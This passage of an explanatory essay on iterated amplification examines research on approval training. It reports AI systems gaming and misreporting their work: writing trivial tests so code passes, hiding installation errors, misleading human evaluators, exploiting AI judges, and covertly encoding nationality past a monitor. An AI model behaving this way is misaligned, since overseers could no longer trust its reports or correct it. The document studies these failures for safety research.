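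One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data containing no linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it would fail to solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because each new pass would start with the same weights, never trained on linear algebra, and the notes would make no more sense to it than the textbooks did. He said nobody had run this experiment. The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought that reinforcement learning might teach a future model to write explanations that it could use. Another commenter blamed transformers rather than imitation, because a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of learning steps in each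 pass. The experiment could settle part of this dispute, but only for the models tested.

The objection applies less directly to amplification than it seems to, because M has little long-term learning to reproduce. H works on each question only briefly, for a day at most in the version Yudkowsky criticised, and few people develop a new field in a day. But the tree then has to do by splitting questions what a scientist does through years of study, which raises Dai's worry about creative insight again.

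Amplification also changes M's weights in every round, so the system as a whole could keep learning even though each M is frozen. Byrnes would credit that learning to the outer loop, not to imitation. He also doubts that language models left to train on their own output can develop useful new concepts and store them in their weights. When a commenter cited a recent system for mathematics as evidence that they could, he pointed out that it used a proof checker, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. Iterated amplification has people in the loop but no proof checker, so success in mathematics would not show that it can make discoveries in other fields.

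If an imitator stops improving, developers could add a learning algorithm with a different objective, but the argument that imitators are safe would then no longer apply to the resulting system. For example, a Pac-Man program that starts out copying players who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it goes on to train for points. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that penalizing a reinforcement learner for straying from an imitator can fail to keep it in check.

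## What happens when the model learns to exploit the overseer's approval?

Approval training doesn't require M to match its overseer, so a small M can still learn to give the best answer it can produce. But "best" here means rated highest by the overseer, and the overseer rates some answers higher than they deserve. During training, M tends to find these answers and learn to give them.

### How one persuasive answer takes over

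Wei Dai described this process in the comments on William_S's 2019 post. Suppose the amplified overseer has a weakness, such as an adversarial example, which is an input that it badly misjudges even though the input looks ordinary. Approval training repeatedly samples answers from M, and eventually one exploits the weakness and earns a high rating. The update makes M more likely to give that answer, which earns a high rating again and is reinforced further. After enough training, M gives it most of the time.

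Longer training makes M more likely to find answers that exploit the overseer's approval. If one in a million of M's answers would fool the overseer, a run that samples ten thousand answers has about a 1% chance of including one, while a run that samples ten million will almost certainly include several. M doesn't need to plan any of this, because the updates reinforce whatever answers the overseer approves.

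The takeover may also be hard to notice in time. Suppose M chooses between a true answer and a false one that H rates one point higher, and initially gives the false one once in a thousand attempts. With exact average updates, the probability p of the false answer grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Growth is very slow at first because M seldom gives the false answer and so is seldom rewarded for it. About nine-tenths of the training needed to raise p from 0.1% to 50% happens before p reaches 1%. Halfway through that training, M still gives the false answer only twice in a thousand attempts, so a developer who reads a hundred samples will probably see nothing wrong.

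Dai thought that approval could fail in two ways. M may find answers that the human approves of but shouldn't. M may also find answers that the human would reject but that the reward model, which is trained to predict the human's ratings, scores highly. More human ratings can correct the second kind of error but not the first.

### Does copying a person avoid the problem?

Rohin Shah asked Dai why imitation would be any safer. If a person's approval is unsafe in some situations, the person's behaviour may be unsafe too, and an imitator would copy it. A prediction of what the person would do can also be wrong, just as an estimate of their approval can.

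Dai answered that a human mind doesn't optimise hard enough to leave the range of inputs where its approval is reliable, or perhaps that it has a "proposal generator" which only suggests actions that are very probably inside that range. A system that only predicts what the person would do is similarly unlikely to stray far from the cases where its predictions are accurate.

An engineer explaining a server failure might think of five explanations, all based on experience with servers, and it is very unlikely that one of them would be a text that overpowers anyone who reads it. Approval training is much more likely to find such a text, because it samples ten million answers and reinforces the ones rated highest. Shah is right that imitation copies ordinary mistakes, so a model that imitates a careless engineer will be careless. But the model makes those mistakes only as often as the engineer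 does, whereas approval training makes a mistake more common if the overseer likes it.

Dai's argument depends on how H works. An H who compares thousands of drafts before answering leaves the safe range just as a reinforcement learner does, which is why Saunders thought the problem affects both versions. Even if H's own ideas are safe, the replies H reads from M during amplification may not be. One misleading reply can put an idea into H's answer that H would never have had alone.

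### Can the overseer keep up?

Saunders hoped that the overseer could spend more effort on each answer as training samples more answers, and that it could reject anything doubtful. He did not work out either idea in detail, but some arithmetic shows what each would require.

Suppose that each extra hour of checking exposes half of the remaining persuasive falsehoods. Ten more hours then leave about one in a thousand, so training can sample a thousand times as many answers without letting more falsehoods through. That would take a lot of checking, but it would be possible. Saunders hoped that enough checking would expose any falsehood. Even if so, some answers may need more checking than others, so no fixed number of hours is safe, and a longer search will turn up answers that need more. If instead one falsehood in a hundred survives any amount of checking, extra hours stop helping once only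 those are left.

The extra checking also consists largely of more questions to copies of M, which may all share the same blind spot.

A strict overseer might pass one good answer in ten and one persuasive falsehood in ten thousand. Compared with an overseer that passes everything, training would have to sample ten times as many answers to find the same number of good ones. It would also encounter ten times as many falsehoods, but only a thousandth as many would get through. If one of these earns the highest rating, though, continued training will still favour it. The good answers that the overseer rejects may also include the unfamiliar ideas that made approval attractive in the first place.

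### Hiding things from the inspector

Hubinger worries about deception and catastrophic behaviour as well as bad answers. In the version of approval-based amplification he reviewed in 2020, the amplified overseer also inspects M for signs of these, and training lowers the probability of catastrophe that the overseer reports. Because inspection is a kind of judgement, developers could combine it with the evaluation of M's answers in a single approval score. M could then raise its score by being safe or by only seeming safe.

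Hubinger wrote that approval "directly incentivizes" M to fool H. He thought this might make M more deceptive in general and more likely to withhold information from H during an inspection. If the inspection covers M's internal workings, M might also learn to make them hard to read, for instance to hide how it games the ratings. M would then be less likely to be safe, and developers would find it harder to become confident that it is.

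Imitation doesn't entirely remove this risk. If training rewards an imitator for passing inspections, it may also learn to pass without having the property the inspector is looking for. But unlike approval, imitation gives M no additional reason to fool H in its ordinary answers. Hubinger did not say whether the extra risk from approval outweighs the better inspection that a more helpful M might make possible, and argument alone can't settle that.

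He also pointed out that some bad ideas take longer to fail than others. If a plan for defending a network reads well but breaks down in its first test, the developers soon learn that the ratings were misleading. Another plan may fail only when an attacker arrives two years later. Until then, approval training will look more successful than it is, and developers who compare the two versions of amplification by early results may prefer approval for the wrong reason.

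### How far can training push a reward model?

The overseer in each experiment below was a person, a model standing in for a person, or a single AI judge. None of the experiments used a person who consults copies of the model being trained, so they apply to amplification only by analogy.

The best-known measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who used language models from the now-old GPT-3 series. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they studied what happens when training optimises heavily for a learned estimate of approval. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised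 a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, much as an H who compares drafts would. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from, KL(optimised‖initial), and let R be the gain in gold score. The formulas that fit best were

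best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. By these formulas, best-of-n improves answers most at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than before optimisation. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gains at about 2.7 times that distance.

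For best-of-n the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so one can convert distance into a number of drafts. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

| Answers compared (n) | Distance d | Gain in true score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is gradual in these units because each step in d takes many more drafts than the last. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then checked it against a new run with up to 60,000. They report that their formulas predict accurately.

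Gao and colleagues explain the two terms by different failures. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in true score is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy score, equal to the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, on average half of the gain in proxy score is noise. Such noise reduces the expected gain in true score but never turns it into a loss, so something else must make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen models trained in this way write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

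Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons held up better under optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the optimised model larger had less effect than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. This result comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas may break down for models that are.

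They worked out what would happen if developers collected fresh judgements and retrained the proxy k times along the way. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final score becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so ten rounds of fresh data add about 2.3βd. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Iterated amplification would collect fresh judgements in every round anyway, which counts in its favour. But their calculation keeps the judge fixed, whereas in amplification each new judge includes copies of the model that has just been learning to exploit the last reward model.

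*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as a proxy for the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results well, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

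These experiments measure only the second of Dai's two failures, in which the estimate of approval goes wrong. The gold model's score is correct by definition, so the experiments cannot include a case in which the overseer is fooled.

### When the overseer cannot see everything

A person can be fooled because they can't see everything that matters. In 2017 work on learning from comparisons by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the human evaluators approved because they misread its movements.

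Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned such cases into mathematics. In their model an agent acts, and a person who sees only part of what happened rates the result. Let s be the full course of events, O(s) what the person sees of it, and G(s) its true value. The person forms a belief B about what probably happened. The value that the person assigns is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

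where the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the person considers possible. A learner that trains on such ratings maximises G_obs instead of G.

Their leading example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress its own error messages. The person sees only the log. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the assistant either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. To use invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 (because the user finds out late) and no attempt 0. Suppose also that a person who sees a silent log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is hiding a failure.

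| What the assistant does | True average value | Value as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |

Training on this person's ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors. A little suspicion doesn't prevent this, because with these numbers hiding errors earns higher ratings until the person thinks that a log showing no errors means a hidden failure more than five times in six.

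Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better because it makes the person overestimate the results more than they would under the truly best behaviour. The opposite failure, overjustification, happens when the person is too suspicious. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, the person may think the assistant did no work. The assistant may then print pages of unwanted detail to show that it succeeded, which gives the person a more accurate picture but makes its work worse.

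Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under that assumption, if a policy is optimal according to the person's ratings but not in truth, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that doesn't get the best ratings. The theorem doesn't imply that such a gap between ratings and truth always arises. If the person's beliefs happen to rank the policies correctly, the policies with the best ratings are also truly optimal.

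Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* explains the idea with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. As the child, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, would sweep dirt under the couch (inflation) or carry the broom through the living room so his parents saw him working (overjustification). He stressed that the definition doesn't depend on what the agent knows or intends, so it covers an agent that found the trick by trial and error, which is also how Dai expected the persuasive answer to take over. Filan remarked that someone worried about an AI misbehaving might welcome overjustification, since it keeps the overseer informed.

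Lang and colleagues suggest a remedy that resembles amplification. They think it would help if the person could question the AI about the parts of the world that matter, bringing the situation closer to full observation. An amplified overseer can ask a copy of M whether the installation failed, though the copy may hide the failure too. Lang and colleagues add that the person would have to extract the AI's beliefs and translate them into human terms, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

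### Does training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two language models of about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than today's. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

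The reading task used two reward models, one trained on ratings of answers to such questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. There were too few human ratings for programming, so the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study in which people judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

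They then hired 35 people with reading experience and 10 students who knew the programming language. Each evaluator saw an answer without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training, and had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program. Evaluators earned a higher bonus for correct verdicts.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
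|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval but hardly changed how often the models were right. The trained reading model invented statistics, chose quotations selectively and argued for wrong answers without contradicting itself. The untrained one often switched from defending one option to defending the other. Evaluators couldn't easily follow the trained programming model's tangled code, so they relied on tests, and its faulty programs passed every test they wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

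Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later went through the code, and in their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they argue that the setup of the reading experiment made honest success nearly impossible. The reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but never the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, and by their estimate 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from that part, so training could teach it to write convincing arguments for those questions but not to find the right answers.

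They repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model that could read the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model too, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, disappeared. They also found that the programming task's setup had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat that experiment.

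Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wrote that many developers cut texts short for lack of computing power. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real people can't check a long document in the time they have. They still claim that the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

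The critics' evidence is limited because they ran no study with people and could afford few training runs. When they put the missing information problem back in a run with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking was already gone, so missing information alone can't explain the original result. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

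Given the dispute, the original finding is only weak evidence that ordinary approval training produces misleading models. It is better evidence about training with a judge who can't check answers, where the model learned to give convincing answers without learning to give correct ones. This makes the finding more useful for approval-based amplification, which splits questions and is meant to let the judge check. An H with three minutes can't read a long passage, but can ask ten copies of M to read a part each.

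### Would a stronger judge help?

Developers now often use one language model to grade another, and several papers from 2026 describe the mistakes these judges make. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had models write a missing section of a good scientific paper and compared it with the human experts' original. Judges that compared the two directly, or scored them against a checklist written by a language model, preferred the work of GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8 to high-quality human writing. After the researchers tuned the checklists on examples of good human writing, the human sections scored higher than the models' on papers not used for tuning. Training a model against the untuned judges would teach it to write more as models already do.

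This isn't yet exploitation, because the preference existed before any training. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) comes closer. It compares a language model and six variants trained on an AI judge's scores, each tested in an ordinary mode and a continuously running one. The first judge scored all seven higher in the continuous mode, by up to 8.4%. A second judge, from a different model family than both the reward model and the model that generated the training data, scored all seven lower in that mode. The two judges' rankings of the models were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.07), though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers concluded that the first judge had largely rewarded visible reasoning and a familiar style. By objective measures, training on a judge's scores also suppressed speech in agents that won by that judge's scoring.

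A judge's errors matter more when they are predictable. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trains models to answer short factual questions. A model earns one point if an AI grader accepts its answer, nothing if the grader rejects it, and half a point if it says "I don't know." The expected reward for answering is therefore the probability that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts confident wrong dates 60% of the time, a model that hasn't learned a date earns more by inventing one than by saying "I don't know." If the grader rejects most correct answers on some subject, the model earns more by saying "I don't know" even when it could answer correctly. The paper checks for this by counting how often a model says "I don't know" to questions that it got right before training. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of another predictable error,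 that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers.

Some evidence suggests that better judges are harder to exploit. Larger proxy reward models withstood more optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the reading model learned to answer correctly when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both it and its judge the passage. Neither experiment tested whether assistance makes a human judge harder to exploit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the ability of their evaluators, but they called for tests of AI assistance, such as splitting up tasks, criticism by another model and debate. They noted that most earlier work on these methods had not tested them on misleading errors.

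An amplified overseer would need to pass such a test, but H's assistants are copies of M, the model H is judging, so they have learned whatever M has learned about winning approval. The judges in these experiments did not have this handicap. In *Never Stop Thinking*, the mistake came to light because the second judge came from a different model family. Developers could test how much the shared training matters by giving some overseers separately trained helpers and comparing how many false answers each group accepts.

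## Does rewarding one step at a time make approval safer?

The misleading answers described so far each won approval on their own. An AI agent that works over many steps can also weaken the check on its work, or change what the overseer believes, to get a higher rating later. One proposed remedy is to score each step separately and never pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

### Approval now and approval later

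Christiano's approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest, but does not try to maximize the approval it receives. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes this rating as how good the human operator would consider the action "upon reflection". An exact version would need to define "the operator" and "upon reflection".

Christiano gave an example of the difference. Suppose one action causes the overseer, Hugh, to raise all his ratings by 0.2. Hugh always rates a second, honest action 0.1 higher than the first, whether or not anyone has influenced him. With invented starting values, the ratings are:

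| Who gives the rating | Honest action | Manipulative action |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hugh after the manipulation | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An agent that seeks future approval compares the ratings it would end up with. Honesty leaves Hugh as he is and earns 0.6, while manipulation changes him and earns 0.7, so the agent manipulates him. An approval-directed agent compares the two actions within one row. The honest action is rated higher in both rows, so the agent chooses it even if it expects the manipulated Hugh to do the rating.

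This comparison needs Hugh's opinion of actions the agent did not take. In approval-based amplification, H reads M's answer and then rates it. If reading the answer changes H, a manipulative answer earns 0.7 and an honest one 0.6. Training on such ratings therefore produces an approval-directed agent only if no single action can influence its own rating. As a partial protection, Christiano suggested making each action too small to contain a whole attempt to seize control.

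### Who judges the plan?

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of the signal meant to measure its success. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, describes an "easy problem" of wireheading. An agent that predicts its reward and acts to maximise it has a reason to hack whatever supplies the reward. For example, an agent that defends a network could overwrite the file that holds its score. Demski's solution is for the agent to assess plans with its current utility function. If that function values working servers, a plan to overwrite the file rates poorly because it would not help the servers.

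In the "hard problem", the score comes from a person, whom the agent can deceive or manipulate. Byrnes, who retold Demski's argument in 2026, explains the approval-directed agent as a parallel solution, in which the person's present self judges the plan. A plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly because the present overseer would hate the idea, even though the brainwashed overseer might give it full marks.

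One critic replied that both problems rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning, because reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. The critic is right that an agent need not aim for a high score, but training can reinforce accidental tampering just as it reinforces an answer that happens to be persuasive.

Byrnes sees two difficulties in building the second kind of agent. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AI work might involve billions or trillions. Nobody can hire enough people to judge them all, so a learned model has to replace the overseer, and its judgments may differ from the overseer's. The model is also limited to what the overseer knows. If an agent trying to invent new nanotechnology considers a plan in terms that no human expert understands, an imitation of today's expert can't evaluate it.

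Christiano proposed iterated amplification partly to deal with these two difficulties. Byrnes rejects it as a dead end, partly because he doubts that imitators can keep learning, but he wants to keep approval-direction. He thinks people are sometimes approval-directed. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest too. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval but doesn't want to win it by a trick, because as soon as he thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes suspects that the human brain has an innate reward for imagined approval, and that an AI built on similar principles could have one.

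A commenter asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was only trying to understand one mechanism. His example shows that a mind can reject a manipulative plan while still forming it, but not how to train an AI so that its imagined overseer stays accurate.

### Training without credit for later rewards

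Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The optimization is myopic because training adjusts each action only for its immediate reward. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer's rating takes into account how useful the action will be later.

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i, aᵢ for the action taken there and r for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the aᵢ that maximises

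r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ],

where E is an average over what may happen next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum over later steps with a rating:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, the engineers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual policy gradient.

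Suppose an agent must first write a check for whether a server is healthy and then repair the server. The overseer scores a thorough check 0.9 and a trivial one 0.7. The agent's repairs earn 0.5 on average under the thorough check and 1 under the trivial one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours the trivial check, with a total of 1.7 against 1.4. MONA rewards the check only with the overseer's score, so it favours the thorough one. This works even if the overseer doesn't know that the agent would exploit the trivial check, as long as it scores that check even slightly lower.

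Rating individual steps is not enough by itself, because if training still maximises the sum of the ratings, the agent can accept a slightly worse rating now for a better one later. David Lindner, a main contributor to *MONA*, told Filan that "process supervision" once often meant what MONA does, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimising their total.

Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of what influences what to prove a result about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of influence runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later situation and reward, but under MONA they reach only the current situation, the immediate reward and the current approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the person rating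 the current step.

Approval-based amplification already rewards one step at a time when H judges each reply to a subquestion separately. Lindner likewise said that ordinary training on human feedback, which usually optimises a single response, is "kind of MONA already". Developers would lose the protection if they scored every reply by the rating of the final answer.

### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues built three tests in which an agent could cheat over several steps. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and the third, the camera test, used much simpler agents on a small grid. In the language-model tests, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA had the same supervision. The percentages below for the camera test come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which summarised training data that Farquhar and colleagues had released.

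| Test | How the agent could cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write trivial tests, then code that only has to pass them | High measured reward, poor results on proper tests | Lower measured reward, better results on proper tests |
| Loans | Hide an applicant's nationality in a summary, then use it | Scored above 0.4, the most possible without nationality | About 0.4 |
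| Camera | Block a camera, then push two boxes into a hole instead of one | Cheated 91.5% of the time | Cheated 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time |

In the coding test, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second language model rated the test cases for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of test cases it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already did so well on similar problems that training would have had little to improve.

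After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The rating for test cases counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so the model lost little by writing poor tests. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Both models tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

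Filan asked why MONA didn't also learn to write trivial tests, since they were correct. Lindner answered that if trivial and thorough tests earned the same reward, training would not push the model towards either, and it would probably keep its initial habits. He also thought the rater slightly preferred thorough tests, though it was told to judge correctness. He considers this a fair imitation of a person who finds ten identical tests odd without suspecting a deliberate strategy. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment does not show how much MONA depends on that preference.

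In the loan test, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, it was always correct to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

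Ordinary reinforcement learning passed 0.4 without setting off the monitor. The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an identical English applicant, it warned that she had very little money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score dropped sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change had almost no effect on the model trained with MONA.

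The second step still rewards a MONA model for picking up any accidental trace of nationality in a summary. Filan wondered why it didn't learn to do so. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding, and said harder optimisation might still produce this behaviour. The ordinary agent's secret encoding also depended less on the monitor than one might expect. The agent still encoded nationality in secret in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality. The researchers think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

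In the camera test, an agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera detects the box and ends the episode. Each box in the hole earns a point, so the agent can score higher by first blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from the expected rewards of an ideal agent that pushes in only one box. The agent did the intended task when it optimised one step at a time, but blocked the camera more often when it optimised over longer horizons.

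Another agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, it unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This shows that MONA removes the reward for cheating and doesn't merely make the agent less likely to discover it. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, cheating appeared only at longer horizons.

These results support the mechanism, since the supervision stayed the same and only whether later rewards were passed back to earlier steps changed. They provide little evidence about how often such cheating would arise in practice, because the researchers designed each test to contain a known way to cheat. Lindner said he most wanted to see a realistic test next, in which people were actually trying to build the best agent for a task.

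### What can the overseer foresee?

MONA's agents were better programmers in the coding test because the measured reward was wrong. When the reward is right, ignoring later steps can hurt performance. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because the overseer would have had to see its value in advance.

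Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He pointed out that Lee thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and that commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense once a player looks about ten moves ahead. Lindner agreed that a panel of experts debating the move might have approved it. To measure how much training on approval limits performance, Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

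Farquhar and colleagues prove that some improvement on the expert is possible. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. MONA then chooses the action with the highest approval, and an agent that does this in every situation earns at least as much as the expert. In the same terms, they call exact imitation a "0-step" improvement. But the guarantee covers only the measured reward, so it doesn't help when the measure is wrong.

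The safety of the method depends on how the overseer arrives at the rating. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how he or she would finish the task, and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
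4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality, and rates the action by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer rates the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the rating reproduces the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their main experiments used the second. When they tried something close to the fourth in the loan test, with a frozen copy of the model making the decision, cheating returned. The summariser learned to write in a tone that made the frozen copy's decisions depend on nationality, even though the summaries didn't mention it.

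An amplified overseer comes close to the third, since H asks copies of M for help. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast accurate decisions without giving the reason. A copy of M could do the same if H asked only whether a summary would lead to accurate decisions. H would be safer asking why, though the copy could give a misleading reason.

Richard Ngo raised a similar problem in 2020. Filan retold his example of an AI that is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, without noticing that the imagined book is propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a long plan to mislead, even though it optimises only one paragraph at a time. Filan concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees the high reward but not the bad way the AI will get it. An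 overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the strange first step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner accepted the argument but thought the dangerous case was less likely than the other two.

The length of a step also matters. In the coding test, the agent sometimes cheated within a single step by writing a program that listed the expected output for every test. A longer step leaves more room for this, and an overseer may judge a day's work less well than an hour's. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. He also expects amplified oversight to help, since an assisted overseer may be able to judge longer steps.

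Even a completely short-sighted agent may stumble into a harmful plan whose first step looks good. Looking further ahead does not always earn more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They therefore say that MONA removes an incentive for bad behaviour but does not guarantee good behaviour. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

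### When a model stands in for the overseer

In the camera test, the approval came from a calculation with the right behaviour already built in. A real system would need a learned judge. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the calculation with two simple classifiers that use the step, situation and action to estimate how likely the agent is to complete the task as intended and how likely it is to cheat. The reward is the first estimate minus the second.

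Heath's best agent with a learned judge never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of the settings only once. The agent could barely push a box into a hole, so it had little chance to cheat, and we can't tell from this result whether the learned judge is safe or merely too weak to teach the agent anything. Longer runs might produce either a competent agent or renewed cheating. Heath did rerun the simpler, table-based version of the original experiment, but the 91.5% and 0% come from the released data and are not an independent replication.

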